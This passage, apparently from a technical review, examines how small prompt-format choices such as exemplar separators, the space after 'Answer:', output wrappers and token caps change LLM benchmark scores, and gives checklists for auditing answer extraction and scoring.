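The smallest spreads on ARC-Challenge may be due to chance. The spread grows with the number of formats compared, and 30 random draws from a normal distribution typically span about 4.1 standard deviations. Qwen2.5-7B's 30 scores on ARC-Challenge have a standard deviation of 0.44 points, or about 5 questions, and 4.1 times that is 1.8 points, which matches the spread in the table. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-70B comes within 0.1 points of its 2.6-point spread, and no separator stands out for either model.

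ARC-Challenge was probably steadier than MMLU partly because of how it was scored. The standard ARC prompt in lm-eval uses the cloze formulation, and Su and colleagues' instructions change only the delimiters in that file, so the harness compared full answer texts rather than letters. A model can relate a phrase such as "carbon dioxide" directly to the question, but the letter C is useful only if the model follows the lettered format. Scoring can't be the full explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B had a spread of only 5.1 points on CommonsenseQA, where it had to choose between letters.

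Su and colleagues had to use generation scoring for GPT-4o because OpenAI's interface did not supply the probabilities. lm-eval's built-in rule did not extract the answers correctly, so they wrote their own. GPT-4o scored 33.0% with the question mark as separator, 48.9% with the colon, and between 61.0% and 78.6% with the other 28 separators. They don't report a parse rate, so the two lowest scores may be low partly because their rule missed correct answers.

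They recommend the line break and the exclamation mark as separators that worked well across the open models. This advice does not hold for GPT-4o, where the exclamation mark was the third-worst separator, at 61.0%, and the line break gave 67.1%, slightly below the model's average of 69.3%.

Separators had even larger effects on tasks where the exemplars contain information that the model needs. In one, the model sorts bank customers' messages by topic. Su and colleagues replaced the topic names with codes such as "class_00", so the model could learn what a code meant only from the exemplars. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on whether a space or a line break separated the exemplars. In another task, where the model had to look up an entry in a list, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%, which the team links to how strongly the model attends to the right entry.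 Unclear boundaries probably do more damage on these tasks than on MMLU because an MMLU exemplar mainly shows how to answer, and a model can still answer correctly without using it.

### Scores below the published ones

None of the 30 separators is the default in lm-evaluation-harness (lm-eval). According to its *Task Configuration Reference*, the default exemplar separator is a blank line (two line-break characters) and the default target delimiter is a space. Su and colleagues set the target delimiter to an empty string, so "Answer:" runs straight into the letter in their exemplars.

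The single line break is closest to the normal layout, so its scores should be close to the published ones. The next table compares them with the five-shot MMLU scores in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), where Meta reports results for its own and competitors' models.

| Model | Line break | Best of 30 separators | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 | 52.0 | 69.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.0 | 60.2 | 72.3 |
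| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.1 | 80.2 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.1 | 78.6 | 89.1 |

Only Llama-3.1-70B came close. Qwen2.5-7B probably had the same problem, though it does not appear in Meta's comparison. It scored 52.5% with the line break, while *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of how spaces affect multiple-choice scores, reports 71.0% for the base version without exemplars.

Published scores are not always comparable. According to *Llama 3 Evaluation Details*, Meta asked its chat models to write the letter, whereas Su and colleagues compared the letters' probabilities. This difference is unlikely to explain the gap, because vLLM, a project that develops software for running language models, reports an MMLU score of 68.7% (standard error 0.4 points) in *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* for the same chat model in the same harness with five exemplars. The command printed with the results turns on the chat template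 and gives each exemplar its own user turn and model turn.

lm-eval can produce roughly the published score for Llama-3.1-8B, so something in Su and colleagues' set-up lowered the model's score by about 17 points, even with its best separator. Their prompts differ from vLLM's in at least three ways: all the exemplars share one message, a single character separates them, and their answers have no space before them. The experiments don't show how much each difference contributed.

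The CommonsenseQA scores also suggest a problem with the prompts. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 52.2% across the separators, while Qwen2.5-7B, with a tenth of the parameters, averaged 81.7%. The Llama model was far ahead on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and a model that knows so much about chemistry and law is unlikely to know so little about everyday life. Llama-3.1-8B scored between 22% and 37% with 28 of the 30 separators, on a test where guessing gives 20%. Its average rose from 29.9% to 57.8% when an added line in the prompt named the separator, so it must have known many of the answers that it got wrong.

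The effect was much smaller in an experiment in the appendix. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B (trained it further) on a public collection of example conversations to test whether randomly varying the separators during this training would make the model's scores steadier. It did not, but the scores were already steady with ordinary fine-tuning. The ordinarily fine-tuned model's MMLU scores ranged from 57.0% to 58.1%, a spread of 1.2 points before rounding, and its spreads on the other two benchmarks were 2.1 and 2.2 points.

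This 3-billion-parameter model also beat Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU and CommonsenseQA with all 30 separators, probably because of better handling of the prompts rather than greater knowledge. Su and colleagues give no scores for the 3B model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the training made it steady or it already was.

Su and colleagues equate the MMLU gaps with about three years of progress in language models. But Llama-3.1-8B gains 17 points going from the best of the 30 separators to the published set-up, almost as much as it gains going from the worst separator to the best. The study's layout lowered the model's score with every separator, and the choice of separator changed by how much. This matters to people who paste examples into a chatbot. The size of the effect under lm-eval's defaults is unknown because the study did not test a blank line or separate turns. Adding those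 two conditions to the experiment would measure it.

### The space after "Answer:"

The missing space in Su and colleagues' exemplars is one form of a common problem, which arises because a letter with a space in front is a different token from the same letter without one. *Mind the Gap* shows that in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space in front is token 423. Nothing in these numbers links the two tokens, so the model has to learn from its training text that they stand for the same letter.

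The tokenizer splits the complete line "Answer: D" into three tokens: "Answer", the colon, and the D with its preceding space (token 423). To score this answer, the harness divides the line into a prompt and a continuation. If it cuts before the space, the prompt ends with the colon and the harness looks up the probability of token 423, so the tokens are the same as in the complete line. If it cuts after the space, the space becomes a separate token and the harness looks up the probability of token 35, the D without its space. The characters are the same in both cases, but the second split is probably rare in training text.

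A tester can also lose the space altogether or end up with two. In this table, ␣ marks a space.

| End of prompt | String the harness scores | Joined text | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: | ␣D | Answer:␣D | none |
| Answer:␣ | D | Answer:␣D | normal text, unusual tokens |
| Answer: | D | Answer:D | no space |
| Answer:␣ | ␣D | Answer:␣␣D | two spaces |

According to lm-evaluation-harness' *LM Base Class*, a space between words belongs to the string being scored, as in the first row. lm-eval corrects the second row automatically by moving the space at the end of the prompt to the start of the answer. It can't correct the third row, which has no space to move. In the fourth row it would move only one of the two spaces, and both would remain in the text. That last mistake is easy to make because lm-eval inserts its own space after the template, so a template that already ends in a space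 produces two. lm-evaluation-harness' *Your First Task* warns template writers not to leave spaces at either end.

*Mind the Gap* measured the difference between the first two rows. It tested 15 open models on MMLU without exemplars, and every model scored higher when the space was part of the letter's token. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 points and were statistically significant for all but two models. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, from 61.5% to 63.9%, and the chat version went from 67.3% to 68.7%. Qwen2.5-72B gained much more, over 11 points, on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text.

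Scoring the letter after "Answer:" as the token without a space gave lower accuracy, even though it seems more consistent with the list of options, where each letter starts a line and so appears as that same token. Researchers have used both methods in published work, and *Mind the Gap* recommends that they all attach the space to the letter.

How closely a model's confidence matched its accuracy also changed. A model that is 70% confident on a group of questions should get about 70% of them right. *Mind the Gap* sorts answers into ten groups by confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. For the base version of Gemma 3 4B, this error fell from 7.4 points to 1.7 when the space was tokenized with the letter. The handling of the space therefore matters even more when a tester uses the probabilities themselves, for example to decide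 which answers a person should check.

Two of the study's variations help to explain the effect. When the options had numbers instead of letters, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.2% either way. Its tokenizer always splits a space from the number that follows, so both prompts contained the same tokens. The gain was 2.5 points when the model answered directly and 1.9 with five exemplars, but it shrank to 0.5 points and was no longer significant when the model reasoned in writing first. *Mind the Gap* suggests that the right letter is easier to extract after the reasoning, so the choice of token matters less.

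A chat template changes which token is correct, because the final "Answer:" ends the user's turn and the letter begins the model's turn, where a leading space would be out of place. lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates* explains that lm-eval therefore sets the target delimiter to an empty string whenever the chat template is on. Su and colleagues were right to score the final letter without a space for the same reason. But the "Answer:B" inside their exemplars is odd, because the label and letter are in the same message, where a space would normally separate them. By default, lm-eval avoids this by giving each exemplar its own turns, but a tester who switches that option off should check how the exemplars are formatted.

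The missing space probably accounts for only a small part of Llama-3.1-8B's 17-point drop. In *Mind the Gap*, the wrong token lowered the score of the model's chat version by 1.5 points. This comparison is only a rough guide, because that experiment concerned the second row of the table and Su and colleagues' exemplars correspond to the third.

A tester can find these faults in a few minutes, without running the whole benchmark:

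1. Print some complete prompts. In lm-eval, the option `--write_out` does this, and `--limit 5` stops the run after five questions. Spaces at the end of a line are invisible on screen, so it helps to display them as visible codes.
2. Tokenize the prompt and the answer separately, then tokenize the joined text, and compare the two lists of token numbers. They agree in the first row of the table and differ in the second.
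3. Read the joined text for missing or double spaces, because the third and fourth rows can pass the previous check.
4. List the model's ten most probable next tokens after the prompt. If the letters with a space are near the top and the harness is scoring the letters without one, it is looking up the wrong tokens.

The last check also catches problems unrelated to spaces. If none of the option letters is among the likely tokens, the model was about to write something else, and the harness is ranking improbable strings.

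### A colon, some numerals and capital letters

Su and colleagues changed the text between exemplars, while Sclar and colleagues made equally small changes to the labels and punctuation inside exemplars. Sclar and colleagues list several changes that had a large effect. Their tasks come from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. The three examples below use log-likelihood scoring, and accuracy is in percent.

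| Task | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| task280: name the type of stereotype in a short passage | a space replaces the colon after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3 | 82.6 |
| task190: decide whether two sentences agree, conflict or do neither | the sentence labels change from [I] and [II] to [A] and [B] | 36.0 | 61.4 |
| task322: decide whether an online comment contains a threat | "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" change to lower case | 61.4 | 71.4 |

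All three are classification tasks, and only the one that compares two sentences involves much reasoning, so they don't show that a colon could change an arithmetic score by 78 points.

In the first result, LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, scored 4.3% after seeing one exemplar. Random guessing would give about 25%, since the passage can concern gender, profession, race or religion. The low score would make sense if the colon led the model to give the same answer almost every time and that answer was rarely correct.

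Sclar and colleagues picked these examples because the effects were large. Their test of 30 single changes on each of 53 tasks gives a better idea of what usually happens. With log-likelihood scoring, 11% of the changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points. When they let the model write and checked whether its output began with the correct answer, 24% of the changes did. Most small changes had little effect under either method, but someone who makes ten of them while tidying a template has a good chance of including one that matters.

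The scoring method can reverse an effect. On task280, replacing the colon with a space raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when the harness ranked the answers by probability. When the model wrote its answer, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 33.2%. The replacement can't have made the model both better and worse at recognizing stereotypes, so at least one comparison must reflect something other than that ability.

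## Checking whether the reasoning changed or only the reading of the answer

A tester has to look at the outputs to find out whether a format change made a model reason worse or only made its answers harder for the scoring program to read. Several of the largest recorded format effects come mostly from the program failing to read answers, but at least one large effect remains when every answer is readable.

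### How a scoring program misses a correct answer

Suppose a model correctly answers the bus problem with "There are now 33 people on the bus, 7 fewer than before." A program that looks for a number after "The answer is" finds nothing, and a program that takes the last number in the response extracts 7, so both mark the answer wrong.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one set of Qwen3-8B responses to GSM8K with three answer-extraction rules. Taking the last number gave 90.4% accuracy, and taking the number after the marker `####` gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which searched for equals signs and phrases like "answer is", gave 54.6% because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. The responses were identical each time, so the 36-point range came entirely from the extraction rule. A change in prompt format can produce the same kind of gap if one format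 leads the model to end with the marker and another leads it to end with a sentence.

A token cap can also cut off a response before the answer. Verma ran the same model on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions with different caps.

| Cap, in tokens | Accuracy, in percent | Responses that hit the cap, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.9 | 99.1 |
| 256 | 51.6 | 59.2 |
| 512 | 92.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.2 | 0.2 |

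Qwen3-8B almost never finished its responses within 128 tokens, the cap that Park and colleagues set for three of their models. A layout that makes responses 50 tokens longer would barely affect measured accuracy at a cap of 1,024 but could lower it a great deal at 256. Models that reason at length before answering need even more tokens. With its thinking mode on and a cap of 256, Qwen3-8B used every token for reasoning and scored 8.4%.

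A stop sequence, a string that ends the response as soon as the model writes it, can do similar damage. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found one benchmark that stopped every response at the first line break. The open model Qwen3.6 writes a line break early in its reasoning, so its answers were empty. Its score rose by 85.9 points after the researchers removed the stop sequence, allowed enough tokens and stripped out the reasoning before extracting the answer.

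Another benchmark in the audit capped responses at five tokens, below the 16-token minimum of the service that hosted GPT-5.4. Every request failed, and the harness graded the error messages as answers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because letters in those messages happened to match the answer key. With a cap of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

### Looking for a token the model would not write

Log-likelihood scoring avoids extraction, but it can compare the option letters at a position where the model wouldn't state its answer. If a chat model would write "I believe the answer is A", the next token is "I", and the ranking of the option letters may mean little. Even a high probability for "A" can mislead, since it may be the first word of a sentence like "A possible answer could be C".

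Both examples come from Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. To fix this, they start the model's response with a phrase that ends in "my answer is:", so that a letter is the natural continuation. They tested this with eight open chat models on 14 benchmarks. Gemma-2-9B gained 25.9 points on average, and its MMLU score rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. Qwen-2-7B gained only 2.4 points on average and 0.2 on MMLU, presumably because it already tended to start with a letter.

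Verma found a similar mismatch on 1,000 MMLU questions. A Qwen3 model, recorded as the 14-billion-parameter version, scored 77.2% when it wrote its answers. It scored 21.1%, below chance, when the harness applied the chat template and compared the likelihoods of the answer letters at the first position of the response. Without the chat template and with five exemplars, the same comparison gave 75.8%, so log-likelihood scoring can work well when the prompt leads straight to a letter. With the chat template, first-position scores differed from written-answer scores by 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B.

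*My Answer is C*, a 2024 comparison of the two methods, concluded that first-token scoring heavily misrepresents what chat models write and is more sensitive to prompt format. But scoring written answers is not always safer. On one benchmark in the audit by Berriche and colleagues, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when a pattern-matching program extracted its written answers and 86.6% with log-likelihood scoring, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%, respectively.

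### Twelve templates and a model as judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of the format sensitivity in earlier studies came from scoring. They tested four small open models and three commercial models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. They scored the open models by log-likelihood on the multiple-choice benchmarks. They also had all seven models write answers and used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check whether each answer matched the key.

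On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25% and 90% under log-likelihood scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the mean was 90% and the standard deviation was half a point. The paper also reports a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but 12 scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the reported range is probably an error.

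The templates help explain the low scores. Five of the 12 multiple-choice templates ask for a set phrase around the choice, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction starts with "I", so a harness that looks for the option letter at the start of the response will miss it. Four templates number the options, so the model may also answer with a number where the harness expects a letter.

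The models' ranking also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates rank the models identically and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Among the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50.

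A judge is not always necessary. On MATH, a rule-based checker was as stable as the judge, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 for both. The checker simplifies mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer. On ARC-Challenge, replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed the results.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artifact of evaluation. That seems right for log-likelihood scoring with prompts like theirs. However, their multiple-choice comparison changed both the scoring method and what the models produced, since the models wrote nothing under log-likelihood scoring and a full response under the other method. Written answers held steady while next-token probabilities did not, but the comparison can't show how much of that difference came from misreading the answers, because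 the two methods never scored the same outputs.

A human check in the same study also complicates the conclusion. For each benchmark, three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates, and Hua and colleagues counted the questions that got the same verdict every time.

| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2-9B | 86% |
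| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2-9B | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2-9B | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |

24 of the 50 GPQA Diamond questions changed between right and wrong at least once, as did 16 of the MATH questions. An average can hide these changes because those in opposite directions cancel out.

Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which is hard to accept for GPQA Diamond and MATH. Agreement across all 12 templates is admittedly a strict standard, because one odd verdict breaks it. If 1% of the verdicts were grading errors, about 11% of the questions with steady answers would fail the test. Gemma-2 probably also had to guess at many GPQA questions, and a guess can easily change with the prompt. But grading errors at that rate wouldn't account for nearly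 half the questions failing, and the models used greedy decoding, which removes most of the random variation between runs.

These changes can't all be attributed to formatting, because the templates varied the wording as well as the layout. One template used "evaluate the choices" where another used "review the available options", and the MATH templates came with different exemplars. The study therefore provides little evidence of how many answers would change if a tester altered only a line break. Steady averages across such varied prompts are reassuring for someone who wants an average score, but one prompt is not enough to establish whether a model can solve a particular problem.

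### Five ways to ask for the answer

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured accuracy and parse rate together. The study tested four open chat models on 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks, including GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Every question appeared in five wrappers, or sets of instructions about output format. One asked for the bare answer, one for a JSON object, one for labeled fields, one for an answer between begin and end markers, and one for written reasoning followed by an answer line. Each model answered every question five times in each wrapper, for 140,000 responses in total.

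Mehta's Format Sensitivity Index is the spread in accuracy across the five wrappers on one benchmark. A second index is the spread in parse rate across the same wrappers. The table shows both indices in points, averaged over the seven benchmarks.

| Model | Mean spread in accuracy | Mean spread in parse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
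| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4, a Microsoft model, did worst with JSON. The instructions asked for a JSON object and no markdown, but 85.3% of its outputs began with a code fence, the backticks that mark a code block in markdown. The scoring program could parse only 2.8% of the outputs, and accuracy was 0.7%. A program that stripped the fence first might have read many of the answers. The 0.7% therefore reflects Phi-4's failure to follow the markdown instruction and is almost no evidence of how well it can answer the questions.

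The study also limited responses to 24 tokens, or about 18 English words. That is enough to give an answer letter, but not to work through most GSM8K problems. With the wrapper that asks for reasoning first, the limit probably cut off many responses before the answer line. This may explain part of the spread, and a rerun with a limit of a few hundred tokens would show how much.

In a regression that allowed for differences between models, benchmarks and wrappers, Mehta found that a 10-point fall in the parse rate went with an 8.2-point fall in accuracy. Some link of this kind is bound to appear, because the program counts every unparseable output as wrong:

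accuracy = parse rate × accuracy among parseable outputs

A model with a parse rate of 2.8% can't score above 2.8%. The regression is still useful because it indicates that most of the differences between wrappers in this study came from the first factor. But dividing the score by the parse rate and treating the result as the model's real accuracy would be a mistake, because the outputs a program can read may come from easier questions.

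### A copied placeholder

The third case comes from a study of a different subject. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a method that improves a model's answers by skipping or repeating some of its layers (the network's successive stages of computation). The original prompt asked for only the final answer, "formatted strictly as `\boxed{ANSWER}`", and responses were capped at 50 tokens. The `\boxed` command draws a box around an answer in mathematical typesetting.

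Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder `\boxed{ANSWER}` instead of giving a number in 43.8% of its responses. Other models began to explain their reasoning and ran out of tokens before they wrote a boxed answer. Westerhoff and colleagues then added one worked example to the prompt, "What is 1+1?" with the answer 2 in a box. The table shows the results on 10,000 math questions, in percent. The first three columns of figures are for the original prompt.

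| Model | Placeholder copied | No boxed answer | Accuracy | Accuracy with the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.8 | 0.4 | 22.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.2 | 98.2 | 0.5 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 42.6 | 22.7 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 22.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 2.7 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 19.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.1 | 2.4 | 19.4 | 19.2 |

The 1+1 example is too simple to teach competition mathematics, so it must have helped mainly by showing the models what to put in the box. The gains across models fit this explanation. The four models with many failures gained between 12 and 34 points, while the two with few failures gained 3 points or nothing.

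Qwen3-8B also shows a weakness of the parse rate. A program that only checks whether a response contains a box would report a parse rate of 99.6% for this model, even though almost half the boxes held the word "ANSWER". A parse rate should count only strings that could be an answer, which here means mathematical expressions.

Dividing accuracy by the parse rate can give too high an estimate, as it does with the same data. If we exclude responses with copied placeholders or missing boxes, Qwen3-8B's accuracy under the original prompt would be 22.1/55.8, or 39.6%. With the example, almost every response contained a real answer, but accuracy was only 33.7%. The model had apparently copied the placeholder more often on questions it would have got wrong.

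Newer models make this mistake too. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, one benchmark's prompt contained a literal placeholder for the answer, and four of the ten models failed to respond properly. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder, and two others mostly returned empty outputs. All four gave valid responses after the team removed the placeholder.

The worked example only partly fixed Qwen3-32B's formatting, and the model still left out the box in 38.6% of its responses. With a 50-token limit, it scored 16.6% on the second-hardest of five difficulty levels. A fixed change to its layers raised this to 33.4%, mainly by making the model put an answer in the box before the cut-off rather than by improving its reasoning. When Westerhoff and colleagues gave the unmodified model 1,024 tokens, it scored 70.6%.

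On the hardest level, the modified model with 50 tokens failed to box an answer in 16.2% of responses and scored 12.6%, while the unmodified model with 1,024 tokens failed to box an answer in 34.6% and scored 37.0%. A setting with a better parse rate can therefore produce much worse answers, for instance when it makes a model answer before working out the problem.

### When the program reads every answer

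A high parse rate doesn't guarantee correct scoring, because the program still has to compare the extracted answer with the key. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, separated extraction from comparison for 36 open models on 15 benchmarks. They told the models to end with "Final answer:" and the answer, then compared rule-based scores with the verdicts of a large model acting as judge. The judge agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time.

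On math problems, the rules lowered Llama-3 70B's score by 30.4 points, 29.0 of which came from outputs that the program couldn't parse. Qwen3-32B lost 23.8 points on multiple-choice tests, but only 0.5 came from parsing. The rest came from failed comparisons, such as when a model writes more than the answer key contains, so checking only the parse rate would have missed nearly all of the loss.

Format can also change the reasoning itself. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave four models 100 of the hardest MATH problems. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% when it reasoned freely and 34.3% when it had to fill in a detailed JSON form with fields for the known values, the approach, the steps and the answer. Fan reports no parse failures, and the loss persisted when the token limit was quadrupled and no response reached it. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36.2 points, but largely because its responses were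 truncated.

Fan's program took the last number in the response whenever it couldn't read the JSON. That rule nearly always finds a number, so an absence of parse failures is limited evidence that the program read the answers correctly. Fan also examined 81 failures and found skipped reasoning in the weaker models and arithmetic errors in the stronger ones, which is better evidence that the reasoning itself changed. GPT-4o-mini scored 53.7% with a prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose, so about 9 of the 28 points it lost came with the longer instructions and the other 19 with the JSON. It recovered most of the loss when it reasoned freely first and converted the solution to JSON afterwards.

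*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) likewise found that, for open models, most of the accuracy loss comes from asking for a format such as JSON, before any software restricts which tokens the model can produce. A tester therefore can't dismiss every large format effect as a failure to read the answer correctly. These results are about instructions that give the model extra work, so they don't show that changing a separator would have a similar effect.

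### Auditing a format effect

A tester who sees a gap between two formats can check the scoring before drawing any conclusion about reasoning.

1. Save every raw output, together with the reason it stopped. Berriche and colleagues recommend storing outputs because a tester can then change the extraction rule and rescore without running the model again.
2. Log the parse rate for each format separately, along with the share of responses that hit the cap. Count copied placeholders and other impossible answers as unparseable.
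3. Keep unparseable outputs in the denominator. One benchmark in the cybersecurity audit left them out and gave Gemma-4 a score of 100%, based on two readable answers out of 1,000. Leaving them out does little harm when they are very rare, as in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), where the scoring program extracted an answer from 99.9% of responses.
4. Read a random sample of the failures in each format, including answers that the program parsed and marked wrong. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a manual check of ten extraction failures per model. Ten can reveal a common fault but can't rule one out. If a tester reads 50 answers marked wrong and finds no scoring error, the true error rate among such answers is probably below 6%, whereas with ten it could still be about 26%.
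5. Rescore the same outputs with a second method, such as an equivalence checker for mathematics or a model as judge. A small trained classifier can also do the job. The one built by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave the right verdict on 93.7% of MATH answers, compared with 73.3% for their rules.
6. Run the model again with a higher cap if many responses hit the limit, since no scoring method can recover an answer that the model never wrote. If the original test used log-likelihood scoring, have the model write its answers to the same prompts and compare the results.

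A judge model's verdicts can depend on its own prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judge models the same ten questions under two equivalent prompts. One judge preferred the same answer under both prompts on only eight questions, and the other on only seven. Those judges chose the better of two responses, which leaves more room for opinion than comparing an answer with a key. Still, the tester should use one judge and one judging prompt for all formats, and grade some of the answers by hand.

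As an example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in two layouts and scores 60% and 52%.

| | First layout | Second layout |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, by the original rule | 600 | 520 |
| No readable answer | 20 | 140 |
| Correct among the unreadable, by the second method | 10 | 70 |
| Correct in total | 610 | 590 |

The first two rows show that the 8-point gap is unreliable. If the rule read all the other answers correctly, the true score is between 60% and 62% for the first layout and between 52% and 66% for the second, so either layout could be better. Rescoring reduces the gap to 2 points. By the sign test, a net difference of 20 questions is significant only if fewer than about 95 questions were answered correctly under one layout and incorrectly under the other.

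If a significant gap remains after these checks, the tester can examine the reasoning. The most informative outputs are those for questions whose result changed with the format. For each of these, the tester can compare the two written solutions and find the first step where they differ.

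## Why a line break or separator can change a model's answer

Some format effects remain after a tester has ruled out scoring errors. Mehta found that some wrappers raised accuracy even when the scoring program could already read most of the answers. Researchers have proposed several explanations, including how common a character is in training data and where a model stores information about an example. None fits all the results, but more than one could be true. For example, an unfamiliar separator might lower accuracy by changing which parts of the prompt the model uses.

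### Familiar characters

A model may do better on prompts that resemble its training text. Su and colleagues counted how often five of their 30 separators occur in Tulu, a public fine-tuning dataset. The table shows each separator's share and MMLU score, both in percent.

| Separator | Share in Tulu | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line break | 67.5 | 52.0 | 80.1 | 54.0 | 52.5 | 67.1 |
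| Vertical bar | 16.0 | 40.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | 42.6 | 75.9 |
| Greater-than sign | 7.9 | 38.8 | 71.7 | 36.9 | 54.1 | 72.3 |
| Less-than sign | 7.8 | 40.1 | 75.3 | 45.2 | 48.1 | 76.9 |
| Semicolon | 0.8 | 38.6 | 76.5 | 48.2 | 43.4 | 69.9 |

The shares add up to 100%, so each one measures only how common a character is relative to the other four. The line break is by far the most common and scores highest for three of the five models, but lowest for GPT-4o. Among the other four characters, frequency predicts little about the scores. For example, the semicolon is the rarest but comes second for Gemma and the larger Llama.

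The exclamation mark is a bigger problem for this explanation. It beat all 29 other separators on MMLU for Qwen, Gemma and the larger Llama, and it is very unlikely to be as common as the line break, though Su and colleagues did not count it. They also did not test OLMo-2, the model trained on this version of Tulu, so the shares are only a rough guide to what the tested models were trained on.

The relevant frequency may be how often a character appears in a given position, rather than its total count. A question mark is common in ordinary text but rarely comes between an answer letter and a new question, which is where these prompts put it.

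The appendix contains some better evidence for the familiarity explanation. After Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on Tulu conversations, the line break gave the highest accuracy on MMLU and CommonsenseQA and tied for the highest on ARC-Challenge. If all 30 separators were equally good, that would happen by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. But its lead over the next best separator was at most 0.8 points, and it may have led before the fine-tuning too.

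Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested frequency more directly using Stanford's Alpaca-7B. They sorted the tokens in its fine-tuning data by frequency, then replaced tokens in question-answering prompts with either the most common or the rarest ones. They found no clear relation between frequency and accuracy. This counts against a simple version of the familiarity explanation, but the fine-tuning data are a small part of what the model learned from, and the swaps changed ordinary text rather than separators.

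### Finding the right example

The separator could also affect how well the model finds the relevant part of the prompt. Models do this through attention. At each layer, the model computes how much weight each token should give to every earlier token, then combines information from those tokens using the weights.

Su and colleagues studied this in Llama-3.1-8B with their lookup task, in which the model has to return the value listed for one key. They compared a line break with a space as the separator. They measured the influence of each part of the input by feature ablation, which removes or replaces that part and records how much the output changes. A larger change gives a higher "attention score", which is different from the model's attention weights. Relative to the average for the other keys, the right key's score was 25% higher with the line break, a highly significant difference (*t*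 = 15.59).

This result does not show why the line break helped. Removing the right key will change the output of a model that returns the right value, because the model must be using that key, but it will have little effect on a model that is guessing. The higher score may therefore only reflect that the model was succeeding more often.

The lookup task is also very different from arithmetic, because the answer is in the prompt and the model has to copy it. In a GSM8K prompt, none of the exemplars contains the answer to the new problem, and Cheng and colleagues found that recent models can solve such problems even with badly damaged exemplars. A separator could still matter in arithmetic if the model confused numbers from an exemplar with numbers from the new problem, but the lookup experiment doesn't test for that.

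Chen and colleagues looked at attention weights in a similar task. The task's keys and values were long identifiers such as `550e8400-e29b-41d4-a716-446655440000`. Replacing the hyphens with ampersands lowered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat from 81.0% to 10.2%. They also compared hyphenated identifiers with unbroken strings in two other models. Qwen2.5-1.5B spread its attention more evenly over the list when the identifiers had hyphens, and LLaMA-2-7B did so when they had none. Each model was more accurate with the format that spread its attention more evenly.

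Part of the effect in Qwen may come from the number of tokens. Some delimiters made its tokenizer split the identifiers into more pieces, and accuracy was lower when the prompt had more tokens (correlation −0.82). Token count can't explain the effect in LLaMA-2, whose accuracy varied even though its tokenizer produced the same number of tokens with each delimiter.

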